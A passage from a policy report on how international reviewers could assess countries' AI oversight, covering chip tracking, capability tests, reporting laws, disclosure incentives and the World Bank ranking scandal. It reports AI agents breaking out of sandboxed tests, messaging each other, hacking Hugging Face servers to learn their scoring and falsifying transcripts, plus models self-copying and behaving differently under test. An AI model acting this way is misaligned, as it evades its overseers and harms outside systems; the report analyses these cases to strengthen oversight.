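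An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day. Remote checks could cover the time between visits. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating chips electronically. Tavenner, one of the researchers, explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and "ping-based" location met all their criteria, which required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

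In ping-based location, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometers of that server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but they can't make it seem closer unless another device answers for it. Each chip therefore needs a secret key to prove its identity.

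The Georgetown researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap, and suggests combining it with a central registry of chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

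All these proposals are meant to help the United States enforce its export controls. An international review would need servers that rival governments trust and the same checks on chips in America. Chips that are switched off or disconnected also would not reply to the servers.

Even a perfect system would only locate the chips. Critics of location tracking point out in Tech Policy Press that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for a middleman with ties to China. Bookkeeping, satellite surveys and inspections are ready to use in 2026, and ping-based location is close, but secure records of what each chip has been computing are not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips for this purpose, because its plan depends on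 telling training apart from ordinary use. Until those mechanisms exist, it would give inspectors continuous physical access to the data centers, far more than the IMF asks of any finance ministry.

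## Could reviewers judge a country's AI capabilities and safety practices?

Reviewers could describe a country's safety rules fairly well, and they could test any model its companies have released. Judging the strongest models would be much harder, because some of the leading tests no longer work well on them and companies keep some of their best models for internal use.

A country's AI capability could mean the best model its companies have built or the best model its people can use. The best model people can use would vary little between countries, because anyone can download an open model and people in most countries can pay for access to an American one. Reviewers would learn more from looking at what a country's companies have built.

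### How a test becomes a number

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes one of the best-known measures of their capabilities, the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The model tries each task six times. Staff check whether it cheated, then fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

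As a made-up example, suppose a model completes 93 percent of half-hour tasks, 70 percent of two-hour tasks and 30 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon at 50 percent reliability is then four hours. But few businesses would rely on a model that fails half the time, and at 80 percent reliability its horizon is only about an hour and a quarter. A review would have to state which success rate it uses.

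A single number also leaves out how much a model's performance varies between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third. Models also do worse on messy tasks with no clear measure of success, which make up much of people's jobs. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision.

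A more basic problem is that since May 2026 the measure has been unreliable for the most capable models. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, as Bello recounts, and warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, testers need many tasks that the model fails, and a task that takes an expert a week is expensive to write and time. Until METR has more of these long tasks, a reviewer could report that two leading models both exceed 16 hours, but not which is ahead.

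METR doesn't test every model either. Its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result, and one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A review body that promised to cover every frontier developer would need many more testers.

### Same models, opposite verdicts

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves without human help. The Meta model succeeded in half the trials and the Alibaba model in 90 percent. According to Bello, Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that they had not crossed the line.

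Both teams may have been right by their own standards. A model can copy itself more easily if testers give it better tools or a simpler computer system to work on, and each team has to choose a threshold for success. Both institutions are in the same city, so national rivalry doesn't explain the disagreement. If an American and a Chinese institute had reached these verdicts about each other's models, both governments would probably have suspected political motives. Reviewers could reduce the problem by announcing the tools and the threshold before each test and asking a second team to repeat it.

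Models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Bello cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that this has become more common and could cause testers to miss dangerous abilities. Testers can also fail to find the instructions or tools that bring out an ability, which is why OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound". On the other hand, Tiedrich (2026) points out in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that inflated test scores can make a model look better than it is in practice. Reviewers could therefore be fairly confident that a model has a dangerous ability once they have seen the model use it and ruled out cheating, but much less confident that a model lacks one.

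### Models that outsiders never see

Companies often use their most capable models before releasing them, and never release some of them. According to Bello, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors warned in September 2026 that companies with systems that automate AI research would first use them internally, possibly without anyone outside knowing. On October 6 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Outsiders could read them but could not test the model.

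The US government's voluntary arrangements could easily miss models that companies never plan to release. In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Without a planned release, that period never starts. In September the White House unveiled another order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

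Outside testers can examine internal models when companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' written reasoning, and the companies told it how they used and monitored AI internally. This would be a good starting point for the technical part of a country review, although no Chinese company took part.

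### How quickly a review goes out of date

A yearly review could be out of date on the day it appears. In August 2025 METR added GPT-5 to its results, with a time horizon of a little over two hours. Nine months later it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 17 hours. A review published a year later with data from August 2025 would have missed this roughly sevenfold increase.

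Reviewers can use time horizons to estimate roughly how quickly a finding goes out of date. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196 days over the long run. Suppose a country's best model has an eight-hour horizon when reviewers visit. If the report comes out four months later, the best model will probably have a horizon of about 12 hours. After a year it will be about 29 hours. Recent growth has been faster, at about sixfold in nine months according to METR's note, which would turn eight hours into roughly 87 in a year.

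Reviewers would also have to keep replacing their tests, which would make it harder to compare results from year to year. They could run the old and new versions on the same models for a while to see whether the results agree. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed the same.

A fixed schedule would still be worth having because it makes visits routine, as at the IMF. A review triggered by an event could start when there is something new to examine, but someone has to report the event first, and a government may argue that it doesn't qualify. If reviews depended on such events, countries whose companies report openly would also receive more visits than countries whose companies hide their problems.

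It would make sense to combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. Countries with frontier developers could have a full review every year and send short written updates each quarter. Reviewers would also ask questions within days of certain events, and visit if the answers were unsatisfactory. These events might include a training run above an agreed size, the first wide internal use of a much stronger model, a serious incident, or a company's decision to weaken its safety rules. METR designed its assessment of the four companies to be repeated periodically rather than tied to releases, and tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. Reviewers of frontier models probably shouldn't wait much longer than that interval of several months.

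### What reviewers could see of safety practices

Safety practices are easier to review in one respect, because companies and regulators write much of the evidence down. A team could examine:

- published safety frameworks, including what each new version changed
- access for outside testers, including whether they saw models before internal use or only before release
- reports of incidents and near misses, and how long the company took to notice each one
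- security, such as how companies protect their models from theft and isolate them during tests
- the national regulator, including how many of its staff can test a frontier model and whether it can demand documents or stop a company

The first item is the easiest for reviewers to collect, but it is also the one they could most easily overrate. Anthropic once set a threshold for stronger precautions at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that its new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk that the threshold was meant to capture. Bello reports that it rewrote the threshold in May. The change may have been reasonable, since companies wrote the early thresholds with little evidence. But reviewers who graded the company only against its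 own threshold would have given it a better grade after the rewrite.

Other companies have relaxed their rules too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain levels of danger, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A country review could track such changes across companies and ask the government whether it had noticed them.

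### What companies must tell their governments

A government can share only what it knows, and that depends largely on what its laws require companies to report. The table compares the main rules in the European Union, California and China. The text of California's law comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of models above a compute threshold, with extra duties for large companies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public |
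| What they must supply | Technical documentation on request, and risk assessments for the most powerful models | A public safety framework, a report on each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Security assessments and algorithm filings for services that could sway public opinion |
| Incidents | Serious incidents, without undue delay | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Major cybersecurity incidents, within hours |
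| Unreleased models | Mostly outside the rules until a company brings them to market | Covered | Exempt from the main 2023 rules |

California's summaries of internal risks would be the most useful to a reviewer. Large developers must send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law limits access to officials with a specific need to know. The state may forward incident reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but this permission doesn't cover the summaries. The law doesn't mention foreign governments or international bodies. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents without naming the companies. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous.

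A review team would normally deal with the U.S. federal government, which has no comparable mandatory reporting rule. The companies report instead to a California state agency that has no duty to answer the team's questions.

The EU's AI Act is somewhat more helpful. It requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets but lets it share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The EU would probably need a new agreement to share this information with an international review team, which is not a national regulator. Companies' reports might also be hard to compare, because the EU's code of practice lets each company define its own levels of risk.

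China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public. Bello notes that the first draft also covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. Officials may ask companies to explain their training data and algorithms, but must keep trade secrets confidential. The Chinese government surely has informal ways to learn about its companies' internal models, but it may not have a standard file on each one to share with reviewers. Any of these governments could cite its own rules to withhold the information reviewers most wanted, much as IMF members can use the exemption for corporate data.

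### Would a review have foreseen the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as *agents*, which take many steps on their own to complete a task. Each agent had a separate virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

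Had a review team visited the United States in April, it could easily have noticed the gap in California's law and warned that an AI system might break into another company's computers without triggering a duty to report it. California generally requires companies to report an incident only if it has injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Whether the exclusion for tests applies is debatable, because OpenAI's test measured hacking rather than deception.

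The team might also have discovered that OpenAI left important safeguards off during tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the reviewers had asked only whether OpenAI monitored its models, the company could truthfully have said yes. The reviewers would have needed to ask which safeguards applied in each setting, including tests.

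Outside testers who were given access had already produced a relevant warning. In its assessment of February and March, METR concluded that the four companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though it did not think the agents could make them very hard to stop. This is good evidence that reviewers can recognize such dangers in advance. But METR's warning was general, and OpenAI began the crucial stage of training the model most responsible for the attack in May or June, after METR had finished.

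A capability test would have added little, because OpenAI already knew its models were good at finding security flaws and was trying to measure that ability. A conventional security inspection would probably have failed too. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. A skilled inspector might still have asked why supposedly isolated computers shared a service connected to the internet.

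Prompt incident reports would have been valuable, but the first signs appeared after our imaginary visit in April. An agent left the first message for others on May 12. Later that month an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, but staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. A quarterly update at the end of June could have included the earlier signs only if someone at OpenAI had understood their importance. The managers who responded to the crash did not know about the message board, so they could not have told the government about it.

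Investigating afterward was also difficult. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. The investigators used free access to AI models worth about $400,000, partly because they had to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the ones METR evaluated. A national regulator without skilled engineers and a large computing budget could not do this work. METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

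California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responded that it had investigated transparently, published a detailed report and engaged constructively with the state. If the allegation is true, even a prosecutor with subpoenas could not get a complete account, and a visiting review team with no legal powers would be unlikely to do better.

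Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) adds Google to the companies whose agents have escaped their test environments. A reviewer who asked every developer the same questions about testing might have seen that several of them had similar weaknesses, which no single company was in a position to see.

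### Should reviewers examine countries or companies?

A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for most of the risk from frontier models, so there is a good case for reviewing them directly. They decide when to use a new model internally and which safeguards to leave on. Reviewers assessing the United States as a whole could praise its testing institute and universities without mentioning that one developer wasn't monitoring its most dangerous tests.

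But a company can refuse to take part. METR let the four companies in its assessment withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also have that information removed or anonymized. To preserve its relationships with the companies, METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR disclosed all this and wants clearer disclosure standards. An international body without legal powers would have to accept similar terms or persuade companies to take part in some other way.

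Governments can agree in a treaty to require companies to cooperate. Reviewing a government's oversight would also cover new developers as they appear, without a separate agreement for each one. But reviewers might spend their time on laws and strategies rather than on what companies do. The FATF's experience with shell companies is discouraging. Many countries passed the required laws, but firms continued to sell shell companies to customers they hadn't identified.

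The best compromise is probably to review the government but judge its oversight partly by what happens inside companies. The IAEA's team in Japan watched inspectors work in a nuclear plant, and AI reviewers could likewise follow a regulator into a developer's offices. They could pick a recent model or incident and trace what the company knew, when it told the government, and what officials did next. Because any country has so few frontier developers, the team could include all of them rather than a sample.

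Some companies would fall under more than one government. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, and either government could claim that the other was responsible for overseeing its safety practices. Banking supervisors handle similar cases by giving the bank's home country the lead and sharing information with the countries where it operates. AI reviewers could ask governments to agree on a lead regulator for each developer, and include any developer without one in both countries' reports.

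## Would governments and reviewers be candid?

Governments would probably be fairly open about their AI laws and institutions, but much less open about their most capable models. Reviewers would feel pressure to soften their criticism of the countries that fund them. If grades came to matter, some governments would raise theirs without making AI safer. These problems need different remedies, because better evidence helps when a government hides its test results, but not when reviewers have the results and are afraid to report them.

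### When silence gives a government away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might reveal unflattering facts even if no law required it. Jin, Luca and Martin explain in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015) that the argument works if buyers can check what sellers tell them and disclosure costs nothing.

Suppose the quality of countries' AI safeguards is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each country benefits more the better others think its safeguards are. If no country disclosed anything, others would assume that each was at the average, 0.5. Every country above 0.5 would then gain by proving it. The countries that stayed silent would now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose as well. This continues until only the country with the worst safeguards has no reason to disclose, and others can infer from its silence that its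 safeguards are the worst.

The result changes if disclosing lowers a country's payoff by c. Suppose all countries below some level t stay silent, so others assume that a silent country is at t/2. A country exactly at t gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when t = 2c, so every country below 2c stays silent. If c is 0.2, 40 percent of countries stay silent. If c is 0.5, they all do, and reviewers can't learn anything from a country's silence.

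In AI reviews, some questions would be much riskier to answer than others. A government risks almost nothing by telling reviewers how many of its regulators can test a frontier model. But test results showing how well an unreleased model can hack might reveal what the country's military could do with it. Details of a training run could give a company's trade secrets to its competitors, and a full account of how the company guards a model could help someone steal it. Even a country with excellent safeguards might refuse to answer such questions, so reviewers should be much more suspicious when a government won't answer the low-risk ones.

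Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, found no case for forcing sellers to disclose quality, but warned that this result seems to depend on assuming sellers can't misrepresent it. That assumption is weak for AI, because outsiders can't check most statements about unreleased models. Applied to governments, Jovanovic's model also assumes that they know how good their countries' safeguards are. Many governments know little about what developers do internally, and some may prefer it that way. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. A government that expected to report its test results could likewise run fewer tests.

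Good performers don't always disclose their results either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them. The government of a leading AI country might also feel no need to prove its performance by disclosing it.

Finally, other governments have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and people are not very good at this. Jin and colleagues had 212 students play a game for 45 rounds. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

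In theory, every player with a number above 1 should reveal it, and the other player should take silence to mean 1. Players revealed nearly all the 4s and 5s, but only 41 percent of the 2s. The hidden numbers averaged about 1.6, while the other players' guesses averaged 2.0, so players with a 2 lost nothing by hiding it. Guesses improved when players learned how often others had hidden each number. This is a reason for AI reviewers to publish the questions each government refused to answer. If an accident later reveals what a government was hiding, the reviewers should publish that too.

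### When a warning helps a rival

A safety warning can also reveal how advanced a developer is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with proof of a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets others prepare their defenses, but a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but over much of the model's range it also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

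This result is theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Mathematics provides better evidence that developers react to signs of a competitor's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

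Governments could react in the same way. If the United States announced that one of its models had nearly escaped control, China would learn about the danger, but it would also learn that the United States had a model capable of this. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes the competitor less likely to speed up after a public warning.

### Can an international body keep secrets?

Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that international organizations sometimes learn more by promising secrecy. Governments often have evidence that another state has broken the rules, but publishing it would show how they got it. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to return and scatter the remains. Companies have a similar problem, because competitors can exploit whatever they reveal. Removing the sensitive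 details often doesn't help, because then nobody can tell whether the claim is true.

Carnegie and Carson propose that the organization receive the evidence in confidence, check it, and publish only its conclusions. The United States at first withheld intelligence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, although it had helped to create and fund the court. After the tribunal introduced protections such as closed hearings, American officials began to share more, which helped prosecutors indict top leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some system for protecting sensitive information.

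Carnegie and Carson's main statistical evidence is about nuclear weapons. They recount that in 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear program, but did not publish them. For *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they collected data on such decisions and studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The first finding is easier to believe than the second. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to know how much of the decline was due to better protection of intelligence.

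Most of this evidence is about governments informing on *other* countries. It suggests that an AI body with good security might receive American satellite images of a secret Chinese data center, but not that the United States would report its own developers' failures. Confidentiality could help a government that wants to clear its name without exposing company secrets. In a trade dispute that began in 1998, for instance, Canada withheld information that might have helped refute Brazil's claim that Canada was subsidizing its aircraft industry. But a government whose records would prove it guilty has little reason to share them, even in confidence.

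Secrecy also gives influence to the countries with the most intelligence, because they can choose what to share and therefore whom the organization investigates. Secrets can also leak. In 2012, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear program gave the Associated Press an IAEA-related document to strengthen the case for stopping the program. Some developing countries already suspected that the agency's plans to use more intelligence would let Western countries spy on weaker ones. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, still considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control, despite the risks to both the spies and the inspectors. An AI body would need to check shared intelligence itself before acting on it.

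### What to publish, and when

A confidential finding puts little pressure on a government, because voters, journalists and investors don't hear about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because the media, researchers and civil society can use the information, as well as governments. Publication also discourages reviewers from being too lenient, since outsiders can compare a favorable report with later events.

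But publishing violations can backfire. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making each violation look more threatening to other states. If a review showed that most leading countries had skipped the tests they promised to run, the rest might skip theirs too.

Reviewers can protect sensitive information by limiting who sees it or how much detail they publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report to governments but not to competitors, and give the most dangerous details only to selected agencies. Participating developers and outside experts could see some reports with the company's name removed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests summaries of computing power that don't reveal exactly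 how a company uses it. A company might report, for example, that it uses three times as much for internal models as it did a year ago.

| Arrangement | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential annex for cleared reviewers | Tests of unreleased models, security flaws | The public can't check whether the published judgment fits the evidence |
| Release after a fixed delay | Older test results, near misses whose causes developers have fixed | The information comes too late to serve as a public warning |
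| Totals, ranges or growth rates | Computing power and how developers divide it | Competitors can work out the details if a country has only a few developers |

Delayed release of reviewers' evidence deserves more attention. AI capabilities grow so quickly that a year-old test result gives away much less than a new one. Reviewers who know that others will eventually read their evidence also have a reason to report it accurately. The release date should be automatic, because a government embarrassed by a finding will always want to postpone it. Some details, such as how to make a weapon, should stay secret permanently.

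It would be reasonable to keep the sensitive evidence in a confidential annex but always publish the reviewers' overall judgment and the list of unanswered questions. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, and the World Bank's experience shows that such trust can be badly misplaced.

### How a ranking changed policy

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report compared how easy governments made it to run a small or medium-sized company, including how many days it took to register a business and how much it cost to pay taxes. It expanded its coverage from 133 countries to 190, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. From 2006, the Bank combined most of the indicators into a full ranking of countries.

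Governments cared a lot about the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) report in *The Power of Ranking* that countries carried out 3,057 sets of related reforms after the Bank began counting in 2006. Vladimir Putin ordered Russia to rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 countries had reform committees that used the Bank's indicators. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries rose by 11 places on average, while the others fell by 13.

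Governments eager to climb the ranking were more likely to create a committee, so this comparison doesn't show that the committees caused the rise. Doshi and colleagues also tested whether countries improved faster once the Bank published the full ranking. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a small additional fall in the cost of starting a business and in the number of steps, but no clear change in the time or capital required.

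Their evidence on investors is stronger because it comes from an experiment. They gave 150 American investment professionals the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income in an unnamed emerging economy. They told some that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the better rank were over a point more willing to recommend investing than those who saw the worse one. Compared with seeing no rank, seeing the better rank did not make people significantly more willing, but seeing the worse one made them less willing, so governments had good reason to fear a low rank.

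Governments also did better if they knew how the ranking worked. Countries with a committee gained about one place per reform, compared with about half a place for the others. The ranking also measured laws more than how they worked in practice, so a government could get credit for a change that businesses never noticed, as with the rules on shell companies. Doshi and colleagues cite a study in which firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

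### How World Bank staff altered the data

In January 2021 the World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had altered the data in two editions of its *Doing Business* report. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

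In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was one of the most important members. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that their rank of 78th ignored the country's reforms. In October the team finished the new edition and approved it for printing. China had improved but had fallen to 85th because similar countries had improved more.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, then asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, who was then the Bank's chief executive and has led the IMF since 2019, took over the issue and rejected the idea for political reasons. She asked the team to test another method, which used only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but this would have helped other countries too.

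In the end, the team's leaders looked for individual figures that they could plausibly question. They changed three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. The changes raised China's score by almost a point and returned it to 78th place. One senior official said Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered the changes, but concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov had pressured the team. Djankov, a founder of the report, denied any role in revising it. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The IMF's board later concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The investigators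 did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing in their lobbying.

Djankov ran the department that produced the 2020 edition. Jordan was first on a draft list of the countries that had improved most, ahead of Saudi Arabia. The investigators found that Djankov told the team to move Jordan out of first place. An employee checked Jordan's figures and found them correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia had been paying the Bank for advice, including on how to improve its results in this report. Djankov said two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had made the request, but they denied it.

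He also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms because he suspected its government had influenced the people who supplied the data. He still thought leaving them out was right. His suspicion may have been reasonable, but the Bank had no clear written rule for such cases, so one manager could impose his own judgment on a country's score.

Fear led staff to make changes they knew were wrong. In the first case, they believed the orders came from the top of the Bank. In the second, they said, Djankov had warned them that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Employees on short contracts worried most, since some would have lost their right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. Permanent staff were also afraid, and several believed they had lost promotions or responsibilities for refusing Djankov. Team members did not raise their concerns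 with the department's managers until he had left.

After the problems were reported internally in June 2020, the World Bank paused the next edition of *Doing Business* and began a series of audits. It published WilmerHale's findings in September 2021 and ended the report, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already expressed deep concern about how easily the rankings could be manipulated. The Bank's replacement, first published in 2024, scores countries on several topics but does not combine the scores into an overall ranking.

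An AI review body would be vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation. The changes for China worked because each one was a judgment an expert could defend. AI reviewers would constantly make such judgments, such as whether a regulator is independent enough or a test was thorough. The body would also probably need money from the countries it was grading. It should at least avoid selling them advice on how to get a better grade.

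### Do governments already court AI rankings?

Some governments openly aim for a place in AI rankings. Levy Yeyati cites Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy, which aims to rank the country among the world's top 15 in AI and the top 10 in an open data index. He also argues that the United Arab Emirates created high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. Several Latin American countries have published AI strategies in English, apparently to be more visible to the people who compile the indexes, even when they had almost no budget for the work.

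Levy Yeyati calls this "investing for the index". His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and nobody seems to have studied AI the way Doshi and colleagues studied business rules. The Emirates would probably have wanted AI experts even without a ranking. But if governments already write strategies to please index compilers, they would surely do the same for official reviewers, whose grades would matter more.

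A testing institute that a country opened to improve its grade could still do some good, because a later government might put it to use. But other countries might relax because of institutions that exist mainly on paper. Reviewers could make the reviews harder to game by not publishing an overall rank and by following a few real models through a country's system. They could also change some questions each time without announcing them in advance, although this would make the results harder to compare.

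### What would keep everyone honest?

Outside estimates are the best protection against false figures about things that leave physical traces, such as chips and data centers. Such estimates helped expose Argentina's false inflation figures. They also put pressure on reviewers, who would have to explain themselves if they reported half as many chips as independent researchers had counted. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank give outside researchers the data behind its rankings for the same reason. But satellite images can't show whether a developer ignored an alarming test result.

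People inside a country know more than outside reviewers about how its rules work in practice. Researchers, unions, journalists and campaign groups could send reviewers evidence that the government left out, as they already do in the UN's human rights reviews. They could describe a regulator that never answers complaints, for example, or a company that stopped giving outside testers access. Few of them know what happens inside a frontier developer, though. Reviewers would receive many more complaints about countries where people can criticize the government safely, so they shouldn't treat a small number of complaints as a good sign.

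Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test. They could also report reviewers who change a grade under pressure. The World Bank had an ethics office and a policy against retaliation, but its staff didn't trust them. An AI review body would need a reporting channel that its managers don't control, and the power to reverse a dismissal.

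Protecting employees of AI developers would be harder, because only national law can do it. California protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities, but this protection may not cover reports to foreign reviewers. If the information were classified, an American or Chinese engineer could go to prison for sharing it. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to reveal more about open countries than closed ones. They can also be mistaken, so reviewers would need to check what they say.

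Secure jobs would make it easier for reviewers to resist pressure. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank reconsider its use of short contracts, write down its methods, and have someone outside the team audit the results. An AI body could appoint senior reviewers for a single long term, so that no government could threaten to block their renewal. It could also require a published reason for any change made to a finding after the team has finished its work.

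Such rules would have made the changes to China's score much harder to hide. They would do less about a director who needs a large country's money and lets the staff know it, so member states would also have to fix their contributions several years ahead. Reviewers with secure jobs may still censor themselves, or admire the people they review so much that they fail to doubt them, as some IMF staff did before 2008.

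## Should participation be voluntary or binding, and would the United States and China take part?

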